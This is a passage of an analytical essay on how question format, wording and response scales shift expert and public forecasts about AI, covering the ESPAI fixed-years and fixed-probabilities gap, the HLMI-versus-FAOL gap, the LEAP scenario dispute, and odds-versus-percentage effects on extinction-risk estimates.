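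Respondents who have to supply a probability might also start from even odds. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) tested this with two groups. The first group gave the 10% or 90% quantile of each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing. The second group saw the first group's median answers and judged the odds that each figure was above the true value. If the two groups had agreed, the second would have given odds of 9 to 1. Its median odds were 3 to 1, a probability of 75% instead of 90%.

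The two groups erred in opposite directions. Events that had a 10% chance according to the first group's quantiles happened 24% of the time, so the quantiles were too close together. Events to which the second group gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time, so its probabilities were too close to even.

A pull towards even odds would flatten the fixed-years curve partly by raising the low probabilities. The fixed-probabilities medians imply about a 23% chance of HLMI within 10 years, so this pull should have raised the fixed-years median above 23%, but it was 10%.

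A third possible anchor is the present, when the milestone has not arrived. Respondents who start from today and adjust too little would name years that are too close when the survey fixes the probabilities. When the survey fixes the years, they would start from a probability of zero and give probabilities that are too low. Both errors would make the fixed-years curve later at every point, which is the pattern in the HLMI answers. This is a conjecture that no experiment seems to have tested on AI forecasts. A survey could begin to test it by giving some respondents 20, 40 and 80 years instead of 10, 20 and 40. Their probability for 20 years should change if people anchor on the offered years, but stay about the same if they anchor on the present.

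Some respondents may be reluctant to give high probabilities such as 95%, perhaps because such answers seem reckless for a technology that does not exist yet. This would lower the top of the fixed-years curve and make its 90% date later. The retail question offers little support for this explanation, because more than a quarter of the fixed-years group gave a 100% chance for 2073. Such reluctance also cannot explain a lower answer for HLMI within 10 years, or the FAOL results, where the typical respondent never came near a high probability.

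**Ignoring "never".** As with a single-year question, an expert who must name dates might assume that the milestone will happen. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that it never will. If she ignores that chance, her reported 10%, 50% and 90% dates are the dates by which her overall probability reaches 8%, 40% and 72%. All three are too early, and a fixed-years question would not encourage this mistake. The error is small for the 10% date, and is unlikely to halve the time until that date unless she gives "never" a very high probability.

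### Ranges that are too narrow

The best-documented difference between the formats is the width of the ranges people produce. A 10% date and a 90% date form an 80% range. In experiments on general knowledge, people's ranges contain the truth far less often than they should.

Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999), in *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, compared response formats on general-knowledge questions. Participants were much more overconfident when they had to give a range that would contain the answer with a stated probability than when they judged the probability that a given claim was true. Their overconfidence therefore depended on the response format, not only on their knowledge.

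*Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) compared the two formats more directly. Most of the participants' overconfidence disappeared when they judged how likely a given range was to contain the answer, instead of producing a range themselves. The researchers suggested that people think of a small sample of similar cases and treat it as typical. A small sample gives a fair estimate of the share of cases below a given value, but it tends to understate how widely the cases vary. Someone who thinks of five past technologies, for example, will probably miss the slowest ones. This would affect the ranges people produce much more than their probability judgements.

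In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked participants for low and high estimates of quantities such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Some of the overconfidence came from random variation in the width of the ranges, because a range that is too narrow loses more correct answers than one that is too wide gains. But the main cause was that the ranges were systematically too narrow, in some cases only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range of that width contains the true value only about 39% of the time.

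The wording also made a large difference. People did better when they gave the two ends of the range in separate answers, and better still when they also gave a median. ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format already asks for three separate points, including the median, so its ranges may be less narrow than those in the worst cases. These studies used questions with known answers and mostly non-specialist participants, so their figures cannot be used to correct AI researchers' forecasts.

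Overly narrow ranges in the fixed-probabilities group would explain a flatter fixed-years curve, but not a later one. If the group's ranges for HLMI were too narrow, its 90% date of 50 years was too early and its 10% date of 5 years was too late. Widening the range would make the 10% date earlier, moving it further from the fixed-years group's 10 years and making the gap at that end harder to explain.

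Skewed beliefs change only part of the prediction. The earlier lognormal belief, with a median of 20 years and a most likely wait of about 7, has 10% and 90% quantiles of about 6 and 72 years. An expert who starts from the most likely wait and moves only 70% of the way to each quantile would give 10%, 50% and 90% dates of about 6, 16 and 53 years. Her median is too early, so narrow ranges could contribute to the gap at 50%, but her 10% date is still slightly too late.

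The table compares the predictions. Each entry gives the position of the fixed-years curve relative to the fixed-probabilities curve.

| Possible cause | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the offered years | Closer to those years | Closer to those years | Closer to those years |
| Anchoring on even odds | Earlier | About the same | Later |
| Anchoring on the present | Later | Later | Later |
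| Reluctance to give high probabilities | The same | About the same | Later |
| Ignoring "never" | Slightly later | Later | Much later |
| Ranges too narrow | Earlier | The same or later | Later |
| Observed in 2023 | Later for HLMI and FAOL | Later for HLMI and retail sales | Later for retail sales |

Anchoring on the present fits the whole observed pattern, though it has the least direct evidence of any explanation. Narrow ranges are the best-supported explanation but cannot account for the low end. Several causes may contribute, and the raw medians alone are not enough to determine how much each one does.

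Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) compared the two formats in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*. Participants chose between betting on an uncertain quantity and betting on the spin of a wheel with a marked sector. One method kept the wheel the same and changed the value of the quantity until the participant found the two bets equally attractive. The other kept the value the same and changed the size of the sector.

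Fixing the value, which corresponds to fixing the year, had a slight but consistent advantage. It produced fewer contradictory answers and more accurate and precise estimates. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it. The experiment shows that the format can affect the quality of answers even when people make careful step-by-step choices. But it does not establish that the later AI dates are better, because ESPAI respondents typed numbers into boxes and were forecasting events decades away. Determining whether either format has been more accurate for AI requires forecasts that have since resolved.

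### Asking about every period

An alternative to both formats is to divide the whole range of outcomes into bins and ask for the probability of each. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) tested this method, which they called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*. "Overprecision" means too much certainty that one's estimate is correct. The researchers combined participants' bins into a range with the required total probability, such as 90%.

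Across their experiments, ranges built this way were much less overconfident than ranges people gave directly. The improvement held when the researchers changed the overall span or the width of the bins. Participants who had used the bins were also less overconfident when they later gave ordinary 90% ranges. Haran, Moore and Morewedge attribute the benefit to making people consider outcomes they would otherwise have ignored.

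For an AI milestone, an expert's answers might look like this:

| Period of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 15% | 15% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 35% |
| 2036–2045 | 25% | 60% |
| 2046–2060 | 15% | 75% |
| 2061–2100 | 12% | 87% |
| After 2100 or never | 13% | 100% |

The running total gives five points on her cumulative curve by 2100. It cannot fall over time, so the method rules out the falling probabilities that some ESPAI respondents gave. Dividing 100% among the dates was a mistake in ESPAI, but this question requires it. The last row also includes "never", which a survey could list separately.

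Bins could also help explain the ESPAI gap, because experts who fill them in don't have to give either a quantile or a cumulative probability. Surveyors could give bins to a randomly chosen third group and compare the running totals with the existing answers. Totals close to the fixed-years answers would point to a problem with how people produce quantiles, and totals close to the fixed-probabilities answers to a problem with cumulative probabilities. The surveyors would also have to vary the bins, since people may give a period more probability just because the survey divides it into more rows.

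## How the event and the answer options are worded

In 2023, switching from fixed probabilities to fixed years moved the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 17 years. Asking about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of HLMI moved the 50% date by 69 years, although the two descriptions seem to refer to nearly the same thing.

### The HLMI and FAOL questions line by line

The two questions share much of their text. Both include instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility instead of adoption. The table shows how their wording and setting differ, based on Grace and colleagues' description.

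| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | Every task | Every occupation |
| State of the technology | Machines "can accomplish" every task | Machines "could be built" for any occupation |
| Assumption about science | It continues "without major negative disruption" | None |
| Questions on occupations beforehand | None | Truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, then an occupation the respondent expects to be among the last |

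The "could be built" wording should, if anything, make the FAOL date earlier, because the machines do not have to exist yet. The other three differences could all make it later.

The gap has appeared in every wave. In the next table, the 2024 dates come from Portfolio and the rest from Grace and colleagues. The last column is the wait for FAOL divided by the wait for HLMI, both counted from the survey year.

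| Wave | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in 2022, the figure AI Impacts published before it made small changes to its code and data cleaning.

The gap in years between the forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL has almost halved since 2022, but only because both dates have come closer. In relative terms the gap has grown slightly, and researchers still put FAOL about four times as far away as HLMI.

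The two questions can also give different impressions of how opinion is changing. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, which suggests that opinion was stable, but the FAOL date moved 28 years later, which suggests that researchers had become much more sceptical. Both survey waves were small, so some of the 28-year shift may be chance.

### The case that the two events nearly coincide

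An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in any occupation, so HLMI implies FAOL. FAOL might come first, because some tasks belong to no occupation, but on this argument it can't come later. For any year t,

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

In the fixed-years format, however, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Each respondent saw only one of the questions, so none contradicted themselves. But if the argument is right, nobody could consistently hold both views. Grace and colleagues write, a little more cautiously, that reaching HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close, and they call the gap surprising.

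The survey also provides a third estimate. Respondents said how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area of AI had taken place since they began working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years, which is near the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. But the calculation ignores any acceleration and describes single areas. Full automation depends on the slowest area, which could take much longer than the median one, so the 19-year estimate only weakly supports the HLMI date.

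### The case that they differ

A job may be more than a list of tasks. A lawyer drafts contracts and looks up precedents, but she also decides what to do next, notices when a client has left something out, and keeps a case going for two years. A machine might outperform her on every assigned task and still be unable to run her practice. Respondents who think of a "task" as a short, well-specified piece of work could reasonably expect HLMI decades before FAOL.

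The definition of HLMI doesn't really allow this reading, because HLMI covers every task and deciding what to do next is also a task. The argument may therefore explain why respondents answered as they did, but it does little to justify their answers. Respondents may still have had two different events in mind, so we can't simply call the gap a framing effect, as Sarma and colleagues do when they cite the full-automation question. A framing effect is a change in the answers when only the presentation changes.

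In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest two other ways respondents may have read the questions differently. Respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. They may also have estimated when AI would be adopted in every occupation, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The word "occupation" brings employment to mind, and employers can take decades to adopt a technology that already works.

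Physical work is probably not the main cause. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, the most answers (91) fell under computer and mathematical work, followed by life, physical and social science (77), healthcare practitioners and technical staff (56), and management (49). AI researchers may overrate the difficulty of jobs like their own. But the survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, seven years before the HLMI date.

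The assumption about disruption can explain even less. Suppose that respondents regarded HLMI and FAOL as the same event, and that the FAOL group gave lower probabilities only because it allowed for wars, bans or other setbacks to science. If d is the chance that such a setback prevents full automation within 20 years, the median answers require

2% = (1 − d) × 30%,

which makes d about 93%. Respondents do not seem to have been nearly that pessimistic. The questions about 39 narrower tasks didn't include the assumption either, and the combined forecasts still gave all but six of those tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

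The earlier questions about occupations are a more plausible cause. Before respondents reached the FAOL question, they had estimated when surgeons and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last and estimated a date for that too. To be consistent, they could not then give an earlier date for all occupations. The HLMI group had no such constraint. People asked about "every task" may think of typical tasks and forget the hardest ones.

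### An experiment to separate the causes

ESPAI's two questions differ in several ways at once, so the answers show only the total effect. A simple model makes this clear:

ln(wait) = μ + a·(occupations) + b·(no assumption) + c·(earlier questions).

Each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. All three are 0 for HLMI and 1 for FAOL. We can therefore estimate from the 2023 survey that a + b + c is about ln(93/24), or 1.35, but we cannot estimate a, b or c separately.

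To measure the effects of the three features separately, a survey would need all eight combinations of them. One group, for example, would estimate when every occupation will be automated, with the assumption about science but without the earlier questions. Dividing the 2,488 people who answered either question in 2023 among eight versions would leave about 311 in each, but each feature's effect could still be estimated from the whole sample, with about 1,244 people on each side of the comparison. The eight versions would also show whether the features interact, for instance if the earlier questions affected answers only when the event was about occupations.

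If a is large, the change from tasks to occupations matters in itself, but the reason would still be unknown. To investigate, the surveyors could add a sentence to some copies of the survey reminding respondents to include physical work, or saying that no employer needs to have adopted the machines. They could also show some respondents both questions side by side and explain why HLMI seems to imply FAOL. If the gap then closed, most of these respondents had probably overlooked the connection, although some might have changed an answer only to look consistent. The surveyors could ask those who still gave two different dates to explain why.

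A large c would be harder to interpret, because the earlier questions might distort the FAOL date by making people dwell on difficult cases, or improve it by correcting a careless first impression. This kind of experiment can show what changes the answers, but not which answer is more accurate. This matters for anyone who merges HLMI and FAOL into one estimate, as Adamczewski does.

Asking more people the same questions would narrow the confidence interval around each date, as Grace and colleagues report the larger sample did in 2023, but it would not settle any of this.

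### Choosing among three scenarios

A survey can describe several futures and ask which is most likely, instead of defining one event and asking when it will happen. LEAP did this in its first wave, with slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if it costs no more than a suitable human professional's pay for the same amount of time in 2025 and is about as reliable as people who do such work.

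*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) quotes the slow scenario in full. In it, AI can write a literature review at the level of a capable PhD student but rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. It can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Its three-minute songs are as good as a major label's, but its novels need heavy rewriting. Household robots in some homes can make coffee and empty a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional human help. No car can drive itself under all conditions.

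In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario falls between the slow and rapid ones. The question had no option for less progress than in the slow scenario and no "none of these" option.

Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario was close to AGI. Because the list had no lower option, panelists might treat the slow scenario as the least that could happen and raise their expectations. Bouchard would have made the lowest option one in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly. As evidence that the slow scenario was too ambitious, the post later cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users did not expect household robots capable of various chores until mid-2032.

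Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that panelists were asked for the "best matching" scenario, and the slow scenario would still be the nearest of the three if AI fell short of it. Panelists were also told that some capabilities might progress faster than others and to choose the best overall match. Murphy argued that a longer list would have made the survey more tiring and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the Forecasting Research Institute, added that the answers did not suggest that most panelists saw the slow scenario as a high bar.

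The "best matching" rule makes the list complete but the answers less informative. If we place the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, "slow" is the best match for everything below 1.5. That includes total stagnation as well as a world in which AI has gone almost halfway from slow to moderate. An expert who expects no further progress and one who expects robots to empty dishwashers will both choose "slow".

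The missing stagnation option matters more the further the slow scenario lies beyond the AI of 2025, and people disagreed about that distance too. Murphy reported that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, so for them it served as the stagnation option. Bouchard found that view hard to understand. Another commenter pointed out that the question therefore mixed disagreement about the future with disagreement about the present. Murphy said the team had tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but that this made the survey longer.

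The rule does not resolve the concern about anchoring, because an expert can understand that "slow" includes stagnation and still be influenced by a list whose lowest entry describes substantial progress. Tereick's argument from the answers cannot rule this out either, because measuring the effect of a list requires at least two versions of it. As Bouchard replied, nobody could have discovered the gap between HLMI and FAOL by looking at the HLMI answers alone.

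### How the number of options shifts probabilities

General forecasting research gives a reason to expect such an effect. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, asked people to assign probabilities to options that together covered every possible outcome, and varied how the outcomes were divided into options. Across five studies, the answers leaned towards equal probabilities for each option listed. The researchers suggested that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little towards what they believe. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it.

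A simple formula shows what this could do to a list of AI scenarios. Suppose an expert's answer is a weighted average of her belief and an equal split among n options:

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w/n.

Suppose w is 0.3 and she believes slow progress or less is 30% likely, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%. The surveyor then splits the lowest option into stagnation, which she thinks is 10% likely, and slow progress, which she thinks is 20% likely.

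| Option | Her belief | Answer with three options | Answer with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 10% | Part of "slow" | 14.5% |
| Slow | 20% | 31% (including stagnation) | 21.5% |
| Moderate | 50% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Rapid | 20% | 24% | 21.5% |

The chance of slow progress or less rises from 31% to 36%, although her belief has not changed. If everyone on a panel leans the same way, the panel's average moves by the same amount. These numbers are illustrative, since w for AI experts could be larger or close to zero.

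Bouchard was worried about a different effect, caused by the content of the lowest scenario rather than the number of options. A survey could test the two separately. It could test the number by splitting "slow" into two versions, one with household robots and one without, and comparing their total with the original figure. It could test the content by giving random groups different lowest scenarios and then asking everyone the same concrete question, such as the chance that a robot will be able to empty a dishwasher by 2030. If the groups gave different answers, the scenarios must have influenced what people expected. Murphy wrote in November 2025 that LEAP was testing framing and the setting in which panelists answer, and that the team would share more later.

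### Shares of a vote reported as probabilities

A separate dispute was over what the panelists' numbers meant. LEAP asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

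A predicted vote share is not a probability. As Bouchard pointed out, forecasting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving her a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and one who is 99% sure would both answer 30%.

Suppose an expert sees a 60% chance that all panelists will choose "slow" and a 40% chance that none will. Her expected share is

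0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 0% = 60%.

Her median share and most likely share are both 100%, because it is more likely than not that everyone will choose "slow". As with a single-year question, the wording did not specify which summary to give, so she could reasonably write either 60% or 100%.

Only the first answer matches the probability she gives to the slow scenario, and it does so because she expects the panel to be unanimous. Another expert might be certain that AI will end up between slow and moderate, and that 60% of the panel will choose "slow" and 40% "moderate". He would also write 60%, but he has no doubt about what will happen. His number describes how he expects the panel to split. In general,

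expected share = the sum, over possible futures, of the probability of each future × the share of the panel that would choose "slow" in it.

This equals the probability of "slow" if the share is always either 0% or 100%. Unanimity seems unlikely with scenarios this detailed, since panelists disagreed about whether AI had reached the slow scenario in 2025.

Averaging the answers does not turn them into probabilities. Suppose 100 experts all think the vote will be either unanimous for "slow" or have no votes for "slow". 80 of them give the unanimous vote a 60% chance, and the other 20 give it a 40% chance, so their average probability is 56%. If each expert instead reports their median estimate of the share voting "slow", 80 write 100% and 20 write 0%, and the average is 80%.

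Murphy defended the use of probabilities. He explained that asking about the panel's later judgement allowed LEAP to reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer, and maintained that the results could be read as the probability that reality best matches each scenario. He agreed that the report should include the words "best matching" and explain its method more clearly. On 20 November 2025, Bouchard then added the objection about vote shares to the post, and another forum writer, titotal, also raised it with the institute.

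By 2 December, the institute had corrected the report and its online announcement. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. If the panel votes at the end of 2030, the result will show how well its members predicted their own vote, but not how accurately they judged the probability of rapid progress, because they were not asked for it.

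## Percentages, odds and rounded numbers

Even when a question clearly asks for a probability, the response scale limits what an expert can express. A percentage box encourages her to enter a whole number between 0 and 100. Rounding does little harm if she thinks the chance is about 40%, but if she thinks it is 0.4%, she has to choose between 0, which rules the event out, and 1, which is 2.5 times her estimate.

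### What whole numbers leave out

Suppose every member of a panel believes the chance of an event is 0.4%, but they all answer in whole percentages. If they all enter 1, the group mean is 2.5 times what they believe. If they all enter 0, the group appears to consider the event impossible. The mean would match their belief only if 40% of them entered 1 and the rest entered 0.

Rounding distorts the mean much less on a mixed panel. If half of the members think the probability is 0.4% and half think it is 20%, the true mean is 10.2%. If every 0.4% is entered as 1%, the mean becomes 10.5%. Rounding at the bottom of the scale therefore matters most when nearly everyone considers the event very unlikely.

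Asking for odds in the form "1 in X" solves this problem, since 0.4% is 1 in 250. But if X must be a whole number, there is no option between 1 in 2 (50%) and 1 in 1 (100%), so an expert who believes 70% has no good answer. Large denominators can also confuse people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), which is about readers and not forecasters, warns that some people think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A forecaster who made the same mistake would enter a larger X to express a greater risk.

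Specialists outside AI have found such scales difficult too. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), experts on oesophageal cancer working in the Netherlands marked probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with the line because it gave them so little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. Imagining a hundred patients with particular characteristics did not help much, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands.

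### The same public, asked twice

The largest reported effect of a response scale on AI forecasts comes from a survey of 912 college graduates, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the 2022 tournament presented in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The graduates first gave percentages. In a follow-up survey, members of the same sample saw ten example probabilities and then filled in X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The table shows the median answers, with those of the tournament's participants for comparison.

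| Group and format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |

The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, by a factor of 750,000, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The difference between experts and superforecasters, which attracted far more discussion, is a factor of six to eight.

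The follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, so it cannot show which of them lowered the answers. The examples may have served as anchors, since the median of 1 in 15 million is close to the odds for the future president. The scale may also have mattered by itself, because people mostly see "1 in a million" used for lotteries and freak accidents, and percentages used for elections and the weather. To separate the two effects, a survey would need four randomly assigned groups: percentages without examples, percentages with examples (0.0003% for lightning), odds without examples, and odds with examples.

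The medians may also exaggerate how many people changed their answers substantially. Suppose that, of 100 people, 48 first answer below 5%, four exactly 5% and 48 above it. If the lowest 48 all switch to one in many millions, the median is still 5%. If three of the four at 5% also switch, the median drops to one in many millions, although 49 people kept their original answers. Individual answers would show whether something like this happened.

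The lower answers aren't obviously better. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 would mean humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, and a 5% chance would mean about 1,500 years. The ratio between the risk from AI and the risk from all causes changed much less than their levels did. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second, so the graduates may have had a rough view of how the risks compare without a stable view of how large they are.

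Public estimates given as percentages also vary between surveys. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in its earlier US survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, compared with the graduates' 2%. The most common answer was about 1%, but many people who gave it may have believed the chance was much smaller, since 1% is the smallest whole percentage above zero.

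None of these respondents were AI experts. The effect might be smaller among specialists, because they have often settled on a view before being surveyed, and among superforecasters, because they regularly work with probabilities. But a much smaller effect could still matter. If the change of format lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1,000, the result would be about 1 in 33,000.

The institute has since begun work on low-probability forecasting, though no replication with AI experts seems to have appeared. A reader's comment on its plans, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then for a more exact figure. This method would not require people to know anything about lightning. The commenter also suspects that the errors are mostly overestimates, because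 people who rarely think about one-in-a-hundred-million events will write 0.001% for anything extremely unlikely. If so, the median would overstate the smallest risks.

### Grace's defence of the experts' 5%

In the 2023 ESPAI, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The survey included three versions of this question and a fourth question about extremely bad outcomes in general. The median was 5% for three of the four and 10% for the other. If the researchers responded to percentages as the graduates did, these figures could be far too high. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, gives several reasons to doubt this.

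Grace points out that rounding cannot turn a tiny number into 5%. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1. She accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for much lower probabilities, but correcting them would leave the median unchanged and hardly change the mean. She is right about rounding, but a person can also answer 5% without rounding, to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". At least a few of the graduates who answered 5% or more must have given a tiny number later, because the median could not otherwise have fallen so far.

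Grace also asks, if 5% stands for less than 1%, whether 10% stands for less than 2%, and what 50% stands for. Many respondents gave these higher answers, and it would be strange if many experts believed the risk was above 10% but hardly any believed it was near 5%. This argument is harder to rebut, because a few answers of 50% may mean "I have no idea", but that would not explain the 10s and 20s. The tournament's AI experts provide some support for her view. Their median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 0.02% by 2030 and 3% by 2100, so they could use small fractions of a percent but did not do so for the later date. However, there were only about 30 of them, and they had volunteered for months of debate about such risks.

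She also argues that if seeing examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longest about advanced AI should give lower numbers, because they have had more time to come across such examples. In ESPAI they give similar or slightly higher numbers. This comparison is weak evidence, because people who find the risk plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so those who have thought about it most could still give the highest estimates even if extra thought lowered everyone's.

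Finally, Grace notes that, to her knowledge, only one study has found the effect, and that even a reliable effect would not prove the lower answers more accurate. Both points are fair. ESPAI could test whether experts' answers show the effect by having a random half of its respondents answer the extinction question in odds.

Grace treats the similar medians across the four questions as a sign that the finding is robust. But round numbers, like round years, can keep a median the same when the underlying estimates differ, which weakens this evidence. A researcher who thinks the risk is 4% within a century and 6% over all time might well write 5% for both. The experts' 5% is therefore unlikely to stand for a belief near one in a million, but it may be little more precise than "somewhere between 2% and 10%".

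### Whether extra digits carry information

If an expert's 5% is so approximate, survey designers might ask for a phrase or a broad category instead. US intelligence agencies have long done this, partly because a number seems to imply more rigour than a judgement about world politics can have. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether replacing numbers with phrases loses information.

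The study used 888,328 forecasts that the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a US government forecasting competition, collected between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers who had each made at least 25 predictions in a year. The questions were 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin and calculated how much the Brier score worsened. Seven bins correspond to a list of phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain". Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, so any forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Two correspond to expressions such as "we judge", which indicate only that a claim is probably true. The table shows the median increase in the Brier score across questions; a higher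 score means lower accuracy.

| Forecasters | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding. They were often right to be nearly certain, and rounding to two bins turns a forecast of 97% into 75%. If the event happens, the Brier score rises from 0.0009 to 0.0625. Their losses also look large in percentage terms because their original scores were so low. Much of the loss disappeared when the seven bins were narrower at the ends, as in the official US list of 2015, which reserves "almost certain" for 95% and above. With that list, the superforecasters' median loss was only 1.7%.

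Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal bins into which each person's forecasts could be rounded without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. The average for superforecasters was 11.3, which makes each bin about nine percentage points wide. This supports distinguishing 30% from 40%, but is little evidence for distinguishing 31% from 32%. The method probably understates how precise people can be, since small losses are hard to detect in one person's record. The forecasters seldom tried to be more exact. Of their answers, 49% were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five.

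Forecasters who had an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, worked in a team or answered more questions tended to have a higher number of useful bins. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for overall accuracy. AI researchers' mathematical ability therefore doesn't guarantee that the last digit of their forecasts is informative. If they resemble the untrained volunteers, sorting their forecasts into seven well-defined categories would preserve almost all of their accuracy, as measured by the Brier score.

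Real phrases would do worse than these bins, because the analysis gave each bin an exact meaning. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as favourable. Even a rough number would have prevented that misunderstanding.

### Very small probabilities and distant dates

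In remarks published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that precision generally brought the greatest gains for very small probabilities. His paper's figures support this for superforecasters, whose median Brier score was 32% worse when the researchers rounded their forecasts between 0 and 14% to the midpoint, 7%. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding improved the median Brier score by 0.5%, and the median score under a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes severely, by 7.5%. Many people who gave very low probabilities would have scored better if they had said 7%.

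Even the superforecasters' result concerns differences such as 2% versus 7%. The whole dispute over the extinction survey fits inside the lowest of the seven bins, where the graduates' two medians, 5% and 1 in 15 million, both become about 7%. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* argues for measuring precision in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds, instead of in equal steps of probability. Moving from 1% to 2% is then about one bit, moving from 50% to 51% is about 0.06 bits, and the graduates' two medians are almost 20 bits apart. That gap hardly affects the Brier score. If the true chance were 1 in 15 million, answering 5% would worsen the score by 0.0025 on average, the same as answering 55% when the true chance is 50%.

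The time horizon is another obstacle to applying the result to AI. The volunteers forecast an average of 76 days before a question closed, and Friedman and colleagues state that their data cannot describe forecasts over several years. Precision was useful at every horizon they compared, but all were short. The volunteers could also learn from their results, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that for existential risk, feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

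The study also did not compare response scales directly. All the forecasters gave percentages, which the researchers rounded afterwards. The study therefore shows what information those percentages contained, but not whether requiring a percentage improves the answer of an expert who would rather have said "unlikely".

Checking the small probabilities would take very many comparable events. If 1,000 events each had a 0.4% chance, about four would happen, compared with about ten at 1%. With 100 events, the expected numbers are 0.4 and 1, which are too close to reliably tell the two forecasts apart using any scoring rule.

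## Forecasting tournaments and games

In an ordinary survey, an AI researcher gets the same payment whatever she forecasts and usually never learns how accurate she was. A forecasting tournament asks many people the same questions, scores their answers once the outcomes are known and ranks the forecasters. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe such contests as a fair way to find out which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities, and on which topics.

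A tournament adds several things to a survey at once, and each could help or harm the forecasts.

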